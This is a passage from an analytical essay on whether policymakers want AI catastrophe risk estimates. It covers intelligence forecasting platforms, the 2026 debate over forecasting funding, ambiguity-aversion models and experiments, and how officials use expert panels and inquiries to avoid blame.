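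*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz 2022) reports that the prediction market and the forecasting competition were often more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, though the IFP review found that the margin was smaller than enthusiasts had said. Their accuracy made little difference to how much they were used. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market in its lifetime. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include the competition's forecasts in a finished report.

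Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. The interviewees included regional analysts, military planners, ambassadors and officials as senior as a National Security Advisor, and their median time in government was 12 years. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible obstacles drawn from earlier scholarship, and an answer could count under more than one.

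| Obstacle | Interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is in charge of them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't act on numerical probabilities |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Few people know the platforms' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to learn a new tool |
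| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | Nobody trusts an unfamiliar method |

The interviews reflect badly on middle-ranking officials. Some interviewees thought that analysts feared a permanent record of their mistakes. One analyst had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job. Several interviewees said that no agency was responsible for spreading new methods to the others, and one said that making everyone responsible for something leaves no one responsible for it.

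The complaints about probabilities are more direct evidence of what decision-makers want. One interviewee said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another thought that the platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers asked about whatever they could measure. A third found the forecasts interesting but not immediately relevant.

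An official could say all this and still care a great deal about deciding well, because the difference between 20% and 40% affects her decision only if her threshold for acting lies between them. The interviews are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that officials want accurate probabilities in general than against the idea that they want help with particular choices. A less flattering possibility is that officials see no use for the numbers because they have never worked out their own thresholds.

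The interviews also do not support a simple explanation based on comfort. If officials mainly disliked having no number, they could easily have used a prediction market that produced numbers all day, but few did. They might have found the forecasts more attractive with a famous name attached, since an anonymous crowd offers little protection to somebody who has to defend a decision.

The percentages need caution. Samotin and colleagues mostly contacted people who had some earlier connection with forecasting projects, so the sample may be friendlier to the method than the agencies as a whole. In their key question, they asked how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage, and they inferred the obstacles from the answers. They counted calls for a senior "champion" as "lack of interest", along with complaints about probabilities, so at most 56% of interviewees said that decision-makers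 had no use for numbers. Most of that group thought that one powerful supporter could solve the problem.

Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, also says that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts, but he relies on a study of the same two programmes, so this isn't independent confirmation. He doubts that a stock of public forecasts will change many minds, because policymakers can pick the ones that suit them and ignore the rest. He thinks conditional policy forecasts are more promising. In these, forecasters estimate how likely each option under discussion is to succeed, compared with leaving things as they are. Spokojny warns that nobody has rigorously studied how well such forecasts work. They are closer than public forecasts are to what the Brazilian mayors received, which was information about the effect of something they had the power to do.

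### What became of the platforms

The classified US market lost its funding in 2020. IARPA develops methods but does not run them, so it needed another office to take over the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, ran it for a while and then handed it back.

A public forecasting platform lasted longer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started it as Foretell, and the University of Maryland later ran it as INFER. The research organisation RAND (2024) relaunched it that September, aiming to lead the world in crowd forecasting on US government policy questions, and was still promoting it the following May (RAND, 2025). It has since closed, and RAND keeps a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people on 409 questions. Many people were willing to forecast for the government, but these figures don't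 show that anyone in government used the results.

The British government built its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). INFER was about to post the same questions as Cosmic Bazaar, including some on AI, to compare the two crowds' forecasts. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British company that sells forecasting advice, says the UK has since closed its internal forecasting market. But in August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice was only an early approach to possible suppliers. Still, some British officials evidently wanted such forecasts enough to look for a new system.

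Whether a forecasting project closes or survives is weak evidence about what officials want. The agencies let a fairly accurate US market lapse, apparently mainly because no office would own it, which could have happened even if several senior officials had found it helpful. Arrow's weather group stayed open after its own members had shown that its forecasts were no good. Neither decision depended on accuracy, and a forecasting office may be easier to keep going when its forecasts are needed for "planning purposes" than when they are merely good.

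Researchers at RAND are still making the case for forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as a complement to the agencies' existing methods, not a replacement. That may reassure the analysts who see forecasting as a threat, but it doesn't give decision-makers a reason to read the results.

### The 2026 argument about funding

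Much of the money for AI forecasting comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good. In 2026 some of its members argued over whether the money had achieved anything. The dispute is mainly about philanthropy, but it also shows what people who sell forecasts to governments can say about how governments use them.

Marcus Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, puts the movement's total spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. He argues that this much money should have produced results as concrete as hens no longer living in cages or lives saved by malaria programmes. He sees no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. He thinks enthusiasts began with a tool and went looking for problems, and that donors kept funding forecasting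 because it had become part of the movement's culture and because it is fun, which makes it easy to mistake for useful work.

Abramovitch's criticism is more credible because he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. He was once the top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold and has made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets. But he devotes much of his spare time to animal welfare, which competes with forecasting for some of the same donors. He also got at least one fact wrong, writing that the Swift Centre had received millions in funding. He promised to correct the post after the centre's director denied this in a comment.

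His demand for visible results is fair, but it is harder to meet with advice than with hens. A forecast that persuades a minister to drop a bad plan produces no visible result, but neither does a forecast she ignores, so the difficulty of measuring the benefit is not evidence in forecasting's favour.

The Swift Centre's director, who has worked as a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, agrees that donors have spent too much on platforms and research. The director says a raw percentage in a paper for a minister will probably not reach her. Her private office or a senior official will send the paper back during clearance, the round of approvals before advice goes to her, because it looks too technical. If the number does get through, she is unlikely to know what to do with it. The director has worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. Senior officials often ask for help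 working out which risks to worry about, and a precise answer to a question somebody else chose is of little use to them.

According to the director, numbers are most useful earlier, among the people writing the advice. Two colleagues who both call something "likely" may believe they agree. If one then says 80% and the other 40%, they have to explain their reasoning, and the memo that reaches the minister may be better even though it contains no numbers. A grant-maker at the charity Founders Pledge reported something similar in a comment under Abramovitch's post. While investigating a forecasting grant to a security think tank, the grant-maker found that almost everybody valued the process of making forecasts and treated their accuracy as a side effect.

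This is rare first-hand testimony about ministers, but it comes from a source with an interest in the conclusion. The Swift Centre earns most of its money from projects with organisations that want to use forecasting, and its director struggled to fund workshops while research institutes received far larger sums. The claim that officials need help with their reasoning, not more published forecasts, is also an argument for hiring the Swift Centre. It is still more believable than a claim that ministers love percentages would have been, because it includes the admission that most of what forecasters produce goes unread.

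If the account is right, a department can ask for an estimate, never show the figure to the minister and still make a better decision because of it. The figure's absence from the final papers would therefore not show whether the department had used or ignored it.

### What confidential influence can prove

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in reply to Abramovitch that the institute has informed AI companies' decisions about the safeguards they tie to growing capabilities, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at important US and British agencies. He said he can't publish most of the details, but he listed some public signs of influence, including presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the UK's science and technology department, and citations of the institute's work in the *International AI Safety Report* and elsewhere.

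He has the most obvious stake of the three, since he co-founded the institute and its income depends on donors believing that forecasting works. He disclosed this, and conceded that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream" he had for it and that both experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In his experience, the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers are often conditional, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. That agrees with the evidence from Brazil and with the American interviewees' complaint that a probability alone gives them nothing to act on.

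The public facts show that officials meet the institute and that official reports cite it. They don't show that any official chose differently as a result, since a body that wanted only to look well informed would also hold meetings and add citations. The confidential claims are stronger but hard to assess, because "informed" can describe very different degrees of influence. If secrecy kept them from giving details, an institute that advised 20 agencies and changed one decision could honestly publish the same sentence as one that advised 20 and changed 15. Secrecy also hides the clients who heard the advice and did nothing, so even a true success story would not show outsiders how often the advice changes a decision.

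The secrecy should barely change an outsider's view of how much the advice achieves. Security agencies and AI companies have good reasons to insist on it, and advisers would have to keep quiet whether they were influential or useless, so it isn't a sign of failure.

If agencies are seeking estimates that they never intend to publish, they probably don't want them for public justification, because a minister can't cite a confidential figure in parliament. They might want the estimates to make decisions, but they might also want private reassurance or a document on file in case of a later inquiry.

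Funders can see more than the public can, and the institute says it has shown them its case studies, but it is unclear what they concluded. Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a comment under Abramovitch's post. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one concerned with transformative AI. The closure could reflect disappointment with forecasting or just a reorganisation.

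The clearest public example of a forecast influencing a decision also involves Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. According to the institute's chief executive, people at the grant-maker told the institute that this prediction had contributed to their decision to invite grant proposals for better benchmarks, and the public announcement cites the tournament. But Coefficient Giving is a foundation whose staff routinely make probabilistic predictions about their own grants, and few ministries work that way.

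Nobody in the dispute could cite a trial, similar to the one in Brazil, in which researchers give a forecast to randomly chosen officials and compare what they do with what other officials do. A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of academic study results, commented under the post that such a trial was being prepared.

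## Ambiguity aversion among officials

A minister who would impose a safeguard whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 3% or 8% may still want an estimate, because she dislikes not knowing the probability. Economists can calculate how much removing that uncertainty would be worth to her, and an experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference gives some idea of how common this dislike is among policymakers.

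### The price of an agreed figure

The usual tool is the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. The decision-maker works out an expected cost for each probability that might be the true one. She then averages these costs, but gives extra weight to the bad ones. Suppose she puts a weight of μ on a probability that would cost her C₁ and a weight of 1 − μ on one that would cost her C₂. Her position is then as bad as a certain cost of

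φ⁻¹( μ φ(C₁) + (1 − μ) φ(C₂) )

Here φ is a function that rises with cost. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the ordinary average, and not knowing the probability doesn't bother her. If φ curves upwards, the formula gives more than the average, and the gap shows how much the ambiguity bothers her.

With the safeguard in place, the minister's expected cost is 25 if the chance of catastrophe is 3% and 50 if it is 8%. If she thinks the two equally likely and φ squares each cost, she treats this uncertainty as equivalent to a known expected cost of about 39.5, the square root of the average of 25² and 50². If everyone agreed that the chance was 5.5%, halfway between the two, her expected cost would be 37.5. She would therefore pay about 2 units to replace the rival figures with an agreed one. The agreed figure would change neither the policy nor the danger, yet it is worth slightly more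 to her than the fallible study in the earlier example was to a minister whose decision depended on it.

Squaring is an arbitrary choice. If φ cubed each cost instead, the agreed figure would be worth about 3.8. If φ still squared each cost but the rival figures were 2.5% and 8.5%, it would be worth about 2.9. Both changes fit a result that Arthur Snow proved in 2010. *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) reports his finding that information that resolves ambiguity is worth more when there is more ambiguity and when the decision-maker is more averse to it.

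Even given Snow's result, some ways of ending the ambiguity have no value. If a study will tell the minister which of her two figures is true, she is equally likely to learn that her expected cost is 25 or that it is 50. The formula averages the same two squares as before and again gives 39.5, so the study is worth nothing to her. She gains only if a single figure between the two replaces them both.

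That should worry anyone who sits on an expert panel. If a minister is sure that the chance is either 3% or 8%, evidence can make her favor one figure over the other, but it can't honestly lead her to conclude that the chance is 5.5%. The panel might discover that both camps were wrong. But if it only averaged their answers and published the result, the minister would learn nothing, and she would feel better only if she mistook the average for a known probability.

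### Would she want the truth?

Some people would rather not know their genetic risks. In *Take-up for genetic tests and ambiguity*, Hoy, Peter and Richter (2014) try to explain why so few people take genetic tests. At centres in Britain and Vancouver, only 9% to 20% of people at risk of Huntington's disease asked for a test, even though it was free and anonymous.

In their account, somebody who hasn't taken a test thinks of herself as having a single, average risk. A woman whose mother and sister both had ovarian cancer before the age of 50 has about a 3% chance of breast cancer in the next ten years. A perfectly accurate test would tell her that her chance is about 30% if she carries a particular kind of mutation, or about 1% if she doesn't. To an ambiguity-averse woman, the test is a gamble between those two answers. She would refuse even a free test if she could do nothing about the result.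 If she could act on it, she would have to weigh the benefit against her dislike of the gamble.

A minister who thought this way would treat an agreed estimate of 5.5% as a loss of 37.5 and the prospect of learning the truth as a loss of 39.5, so she would give up as much as 2 units to stop the research. She might commission a panel, accept its figure with relief and then lose interest in any project that could overturn it.

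Attanasi and Montesano reach the opposite answer using a different model, in which an ambiguity-averse person gives two rival outcomes decision weights that add up to less than one. She has to bet on the colour of a ball from an urn, but can first pay to learn how many balls of each colour it holds. She can't withdraw from the bet, so the information is of no practical use, but she pays for it anyway. If the bet wins either 100 or nothing, the most ambiguity-averse person possible would pay up to 50, as long as she is neutral towards ordinary risk. She would pay less if she disliked ordinary risk, because she would be giving up money for certain and the bet would still be risky.

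The evidence doesn't settle which model describes people best. *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports an experiment in which information had negative value when it made hedging against ambiguity impossible, and the value people put on information was correlated with their ambiguity aversion. Felder and Sevim (2024), in *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited*, show that the ordinary smooth model makes a genetic test more attractive to people who think they are unlikely to carry a mutation, but that adding a dislike of uncertain results makes it less attractive. Ambiguity aversion is therefore a reason to expect an official to welcome an agreed risk estimate, but it doesn't reliably predict whether she will fund research into the true risk.

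### Effects on the policy itself

Ambiguity aversion can also change which policy the minister picks. She values the safeguard partly because halving the risk brings her possible costs closer together. Suppose the possible probabilities are 0.5% and 5%, and she gives the higher one a weight of 0.2. Ordinary averaging gives an expected cost of 17 with the safeguard and 14 without it, so she would drop it. If she squares the costs before averaging, the safeguard is as bad as a certain cost of 19.2 and going without it is as bad as a certain cost of 22.8, so she keeps it.

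This makes her less interested in research that might show the safeguard is unnecessary. In the earlier example, where the weight on 5% was 0.4, learning the truth was worth 4.5 and the fallible study was worth 1.875. If she squares the costs, she would pay only about 2.2 for the truth. She would pay nothing for the study, because she would keep the safeguard even if the result pointed to 0.5%.

Doctors face a similar choice. Sevim and Felder (2022) show in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* that when it is unclear how likely a patient is to be ill, ambiguity aversion makes a test less attractive to a doctor who would otherwise treat the patient and more attractive to one who would otherwise do nothing. When the doubt is about whether the treatment works, ambiguity aversion favours not treating. Ambiguity aversion could therefore discourage a minister from adopting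 a safeguard if she isn't sure it would reduce the risk, even though the same attitude would otherwise make her cautious about AI.

Economists disagree about whether officials should act on ambiguity aversion at all. Sevim and Felder cite Marc Fleurbaey, who rejects it in decisions made on behalf of society, and conclude that regulators should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their recommendations. Others, including Itzhak Gilboa and Massimo Marinacci, think it is right to be wary of acting on probabilities chosen rather arbitrarily. Their argument supports the safeguard better than the agreed figure, because extra caution about the safeguard protects the public if the higher probability turns out to be correct. An agreed figure that changes no decision benefits only the minister, unless it also gives the public some justified reassurance.

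### Urns at the Paris climate conference

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti looked for ambiguity aversion at COP21, the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries for about 15 minutes each. They defined policymakers broadly, including 43 climate negotiators (three of them heads of delegation), 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations, 10 researchers and a few people from business and elsewhere.

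Participants chose which of two urns a ball would be drawn from and guessed whether it would be red or black. A correct guess was worth €50, and one participant in 50 played for real money. Berger and Bosetti paired an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three others. In one, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. Another had unknown contents, and two experts with excellent records disagreed about it, one saying every ball was red and the other that every ball was black. The third held 100 balls in an unknown mix, like Ellsberg's ambiguous urn.

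| Urn offered against the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides: all red or all black | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| Two experts disagree: all red or all black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |

Of the 80 policymakers, 57.5% were ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense, and 15% preferred the ambiguous urn. The margin of error on the 57.5% figure is about 11 percentage points either way. Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 university students, and 70% of them were ambiguity averse.

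The coin-toss urn tested whether people avoided ambiguity only because they miscalculated the odds. A bet on it has exactly a 50% chance of winning, but seeing this takes an extra step. If trouble with such steps caused ambiguity aversion, people who avoided the unknown mix should also have avoided the coin toss. But 22 of the 46 ambiguity-averse policymakers were indifferent to it. Confusion may still explain part of the result, because indifference to the coin toss was more common among people who didn't mind ambiguity (17 of 22).

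More numerate policymakers handled the coin toss differently but were no less ambiguity averse. In two later experiments, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti found that complexity partly explained ambiguity aversion among less sophisticated people, but that the main cause for everyone was how they treated unknown probabilities. Teaching ministers more about probability would therefore probably not stop them from preferring known probabilities.

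The urn with the disagreeing experts is closest to the situation with AI. Of the 41 policymakers who avoided it, 34 also avoided the urn with the unknown mix, compared with 12 of the other 39. Dislike of expert disagreement and dislike of unknown probabilities seem to go together. But nearly half of the policymakers didn't mind the disagreement or preferred it, which suggests that officials in general don't find disputes among experts unbearable.

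### How negotiators took climate forecasts

An official who badly wants a known probability would presumably be quick to adopt an authoritative forecast. *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, reports another experiment at the Paris conference, with 217 attendees, more than half of them active negotiators. Participants gave probabilities that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C. They then saw what the major climate models predicted for one particular path of emissions, and gave new probabilities for that path.

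About 19% of the attendees adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, another 61% moved towards them, and 18% didn't change their answers. The new answers were generally closer to the attendees' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. The Brazilian officials also trusted their own guesses more than the research. A comparison group of 140 business students moved further towards the forecasts than the attendees did.

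The attendees were also more confident in their first estimates than the students were. Their median rating was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 for the students. This confidence was partly undeserved, since only 18% of respondents gave probabilities that added up to 100%. People this sure of their own views have little ambiguity to escape, so a minister like them would not need a panel to calm her.

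Bosetti and colleagues suggest other reasons for the small changes. Negotiators may have hesitated to depart from their country's official position. Some attendees may also have doubted that emissions would follow the stated path and let the doubt affect their answers. Those attendees would have misread the question rather than ignored the science.

The researchers also varied how they presented the forecasts. Some attendees saw only the average and a range covering 90% of the models' predictions. Others also saw the predictions that fell outside the range, and a third group saw a dot for every model's prediction. The estimates of attendees who saw all the dots ended up closer to the forecasts in every temperature category except the highest. The students responded about equally to all three versions.

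The tidiest version of the forecasts did not persuade the attendees most, which suggests they did not mainly want somebody to hide the ambiguity. They may have trusted the forecasts more when they could see how far the models disagreed. Likewise, an AI panel that published only a consensus figure might persuade fewer officials than one that showed every expert's answer. But AI forecasters disagree far more than climate models do, and a chart with a 250-fold spread could just as easily convince a minister that nobody knows the answer.

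### Fear of being judged

People may avoid ambiguity because losing a bet at unknown odds makes them look careless, whereas losing one at known odds only makes them look unlucky. In *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008) tested this using two DVDs as prizes. The films were about equally popular, but most people strongly preferred one or the other. Only the participant knew which film she wanted, so no onlooker could tell whether she had won or lost. Ambiguity aversion disappeared under these conditions, but appeared as usual when other people could judge the outcome.

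Trautmann and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 1986 study by Curley, Yates and Abrams. Having more people watch a decision increased ambiguity aversion more than anything else the researchers varied. Berger and Bosetti interviewed their policymakers in person, so the interviewer's presence may have influenced some of the 46 who avoided the unknown mix.

A minister has a much larger audience than anyone in these experiments. If her ambiguity aversion comes mainly from fear of judgment, then she mainly dislikes having to say "nobody knows" in public. A figure she could never show to anyone would do little for her, and it would be hard to tell whether she wanted peace of mind or wanted to avoid blame. Choices about DVDs may be a poor model for catastrophe, though. Somebody who lies awake worrying about AI might well want a number even if nobody else would see it.

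Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, point out that in typical experiments somebody else knows the "unknown" probabilities. People may therefore avoid the bet out of ordinary prudence, since that person could use the odds against them. Ministers are in a similar position with AI companies, which can test their models before anyone outside has seen them. A minister who is uneasy for this reason needs access to the companies' results, because a survey of outside experts would barely narrow the gap between her knowledge and the companies'.

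### The demand for a single number

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has long criticised analysts for giving officials exact figures that the evidence can't support, a practice he calls "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the 2010 US health reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave one number, although it had to predict how millions of people and firms would respond to a new law. Manski wants the office to publish a range instead.

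He partly blames the public, which is impatient for solutions and rewards analysts who offer simple, definite answers. He also retells a story, which he says may be apocryphal, in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

Even if the story is true, it shows only that Johnson wanted a number, not that uncertainty distressed him. A president drawing up a budget has to enter a single figure for each item, and Congress can't check a bill against a spending limit if the cost is a range. Few decisions about AI require a single figure in this way, so a wish for certainty is a more likely explanation when a minister insists on one probability of catastrophe. She might also just be busy, since a single figure is quicker to read than a discussion of why experts disagree. And officials don't always want single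 numbers, as their neglect of the US intelligence agencies' prediction market showed.

### What the urns leave out

None of these experiments measured what an official would give up to get an AI risk estimate. Berger and Bosetti recorded which urn people preferred but not how strongly, so their data don't distinguish a negotiator who would have switched urns for a cent from one who would have wanted €20. They acknowledge that there is fairly little evidence linking urn choices to behaviour outside the laboratory, although some studies find a connection.

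Their participants were also betting on an even chance of a small gain, while the minister faces a small chance of an enormous loss. Sevim and Felder note that people sometimes seek ambiguity when an event is unlikely. They also cite an experiment in which people were more averse to ambiguity about health losses than about health gains. Officials could therefore be more or less ambiguity averse about AI than the Paris figures suggest.

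Economists are studying the value of such information in other fields. *The value of information under ambiguity* examines how farmers value early warnings of pests when they don't know how likely an attack is. Brunette, Couture and Loisel (2025), in *Decisions under ambiguities and value of information*, study information that removes or reduces ambiguity for forest managers as the climate changes. For officials, the closest evidence still comes from the bidding for research in Brazil.

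The Brazilian officials bid with their own lottery tickets, but a minister who commissions a panel pays for it with public money. She might order one for a little peace of mind, even if she would never have paid a hundredth of the cost herself.

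## Legitimacy and protection from blame

An AI risk estimate from a respected panel may help a minister defend a decision she has already made, even if she learns nothing from it.

### Research that doesn't inform a decision

In 1979 Carol Weiss, who had worked with the US government for years, listed seven things people mean when they say policymakers use research (summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*). Researchers often hope for problem-solving, in which officials facing a choice commission a study to supply information they lack. Weiss thought this hope "wildly optimistic", because officials would need a well-defined decision and the authority to make it, and researchers would need clear, timely findings that didn't run counter to strong political interests. She accepted that studies sometimes change decisions directly, but mostly narrow, low-level ones.

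Officials also use research politically, to support a side they have already taken. They use it tactically when its content hardly matters to them. An agency under attack can point to the research it has commissioned. An agency can also gain prestige by allying itself with well-known academics, or fund many academics who then defend it when Congress reviews its budget.

Weiss believed that research mostly influences policy through "enlightenment", as its ideas slowly change how people think about an issue. Her other three meanings cover basic research that finds an application, officials who pool research with the views of journalists and interest groups, and intellectual fashions that shape both research and policy. Enlightenment makes it hard to separate research that justifies a choice from research that informs one. A minister might quote an expert's "one in three" only to win a vote,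 but a colleague who hears it may come to see an AI takeover as a real possibility and act on that belief years later.

Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal*, asked why organisations gather more information than they use and still ask for more. They thanked Kenneth Arrow for his comments. Arrow had been a wartime forecaster, and his general knew that the forecasts were no good.

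The Eight to Late blog post *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) sets out their explanations, some of which are mundane. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, so they have little reason to stop collecting. Organisations also monitor for problems that usually don't occur. Rivals inside an organisation supply slanted information, which leads everyone else to produce more. Decision-makers know that critics will judge them with hindsight, so they try to anticipate every outcome and end up with more material than they can read. Above all, information is a symbol. In a culture that admires rational decisions, a thick file signals that the decision-maker did her job properly, even if she never opened it.

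However, unused information is by itself weak evidence of symbolism. In the earlier safeguard example, the minister had good reason to buy a study that was right 75% of the time, even though there was a 45% chance that it would point to the higher risk and leave her plan unchanged. Someone who saw only that outcome might wrongly conclude that she had bought the study for show.

### Looking competent and winning an argument

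*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) divides symbolic uses of research into two kinds. An organisation may use research to show that it consults experts and therefore deserves its powers and budget, or it may use research to support a particular policy. A ministry that wants to look competent needs a distinguished panel and plenty of publicity, but cares less about what the panel concludes. If it wants to win an argument, the conclusion matters a great deal, and the ministry will publicise the research selectively.

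Boswell expects organisations to rely on looking well informed when outsiders judge them by their statements and decisions. An organisation with visible results can gain credibility from those instead. By this reasoning, a ministry responsible for preventing AI catastrophes would be especially tempted to rely on looking well informed, because nobody can see a catastrophe that it prevented. Research helps to win an argument only if both sides accept that evidence should settle it. That is true of some disputes about AI, such as whether a safeguard works, but less true of how much economic growth a country should give up for safety.

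Her example is the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research on immigration and asylum. She interviewed nine officials involved in it, collected questionnaires from ten Commission staff and observed three meetings. The network's stated purpose was to improve policy, but it published a study of asylum reception after the relevant directive was in force, and a study of voluntary return was due several months after governments had discussed the subject. Few of the staff who drafted policy knew about the network's work. The Commission sent members of the European Parliament and others what one official called "nice shiny looking brochures".

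The late and neglected studies could also mean that the network was meant to aid decisions but was badly run. The Commission was learning from its mistakes, and it timed some later studies to fit planned legislation. The brochures are better evidence of symbolic use, since officials increased their publicity before negotiations over the network's legal basis. Officials also disagreed about what the network was for. The people running it stressed its usefulness to policy, while senior managers hoped it would support the Commission's proposals or get governments used to discussing sensitive subjects.

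Boswell chose a case where she expected to find symbolic use, and she calls it a "plausibility probe". The case shows that symbolic use happens, but not how common it is. It therefore can't support her stronger claim, repeated in a later book, that policymakers are just as likely to value research for its symbolic uses as for improving policy.

### What protection from blame is worth

R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters who lose from a policy are more likely to notice and act than voters who gain. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) quotes his description of policymakers as "blame minimizers" who settle for policies that are merely good enough. Christopher Hood later described how officials limit blame by giving formal responsibility to somebody else, such as an agency. According to Gavin Drewry,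 politicians also ask judges to lead inquiries because the public sees judges as neutral, so a judge can vindicate a decision in a way that a politician can't.

A minister who cares about both results and blame chooses the option a that minimises

C(a) + B(a, r)

Here C(a) is the expected loss to society, r is whatever report she can point to, and B(a, r) is the blame she expects, in the same units as C. The earlier formulas for the value of information contained only C. A report that tells her nothing new leaves C unchanged, but she will still want it if it lowers B.

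The minister in the earlier example puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.3% and expects a loss of 21.5 with the safeguard and 23 without it. Adopting it would halve the risk, so there would be about a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens and critics say she burdened an industry for nothing. Suppose she would find that criticism as unpleasant as a loss of 4. Suppose also that if she did nothing and a catastrophe happened, she would find the blame as unpleasant as a further loss of 60, but that nobody would blame her for a catastrophe that happened despite the safeguard.

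| Choice | Expected loss | Expected blame, no panel | Total | Expected blame, with panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 21.5 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 22.5 |
| No safeguard | 23.0 | 1.4 | 24.4 | 1.4 | 24.4 |

Without a panel, she drops the safeguard, even though she believes it is better for the country. Suppose a famous panel is certain to endorse the safeguard, and its endorsement would cut the critics' sting from 4 to 1. She learns nothing from an endorsement she could predict, but it makes the safeguard the more comfortable choice. The panel is worth about 1.9 to her, almost the same as the information from the fallible study. The public also gains 1.5 because she now keeps the safeguard.

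The panel's fame matters more than its accuracy in this calculation. Fear of blame may also explain some of the ambiguity aversion in the earlier experiments.

### When British politicians appoint inquiries

In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) tested whether blame affects the decision to appoint an independent inquiry. He used British newspapers from 1984 to 2003 to identify issues that had led to an inquiry and 620 that had not. Because only about 6.6% of all the issues had led to one, he compared those with a random sample of the others. Coders rated how remote the blame was from the government, treating blame aimed at private companies or local authorities as remote.

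The decision to appoint an inquiry depended strongly on short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, a later review, also reports that patterns of blame predict these decisions. The effect of popularity casts particular doubt on politicians' claims that they only want to learn what went wrong, because a disaster has the same lessons whether the government is ahead or behind in the polls. The effect of media attention is more ambiguous, since newspapers may give more space to events with more lessons.

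The study covered investigations of past events and left out commissions that advise on future policy, which are closer to AI risk panels. A minister who asks about AI catastrophe may feel much less pressure than one already accused in a scandal, because she is protecting herself against an accusation that may never come.

Inquiries may not give ministers the protection they want. In July 2004, Sulitzeanu-Kenan ran two online experiments with 474 British citizens, who read a made-up news story about a harmful drug that the health department had approved. In the first experiment, one group also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. That group held the minister just as responsible as the other group did.

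In the second experiment, participants read a verdict that either cleared or criticised the department. Some read that it came from a judge's inquiry, others that it came from a politician. A critical verdict increased blame from 6.97 to 7.69 on a ten-point scale, but the source of the verdict made no significant difference. Participants also rated how credible the verdict was.

| Verdict | From a judge's inquiry | From a politician |
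|---|---|---|
| Clears the department | 4.13 | 3.85 |
| Criticises the department | 6.22 | 3.77 |

The judge was much more credible than a politician only when he criticised the government. Something similar happened to Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated the 2003 death of David Kelly, a British government weapons adviser. Commentators praised Hutton's independence until he published a report that largely favoured the government. He later agreed when the chairman of a parliamentary committee suggested that he had gone from "fearless forensic investigator" to "establishment lackey".

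Participants in the experiment thought the critical verdict was more accurate, so they may have distrusted this acquittal rather than acquittals in general. The sample was also unrepresentative of Britain, although reweighting it made no significant difference. If the pattern holds for AI, a panel that finds a low risk will give a minister who wants to do nothing little protection from blame, at least when the public is already worried. The public will believe a panel that criticises the government's preparations, but the minister is unlikely to want one.

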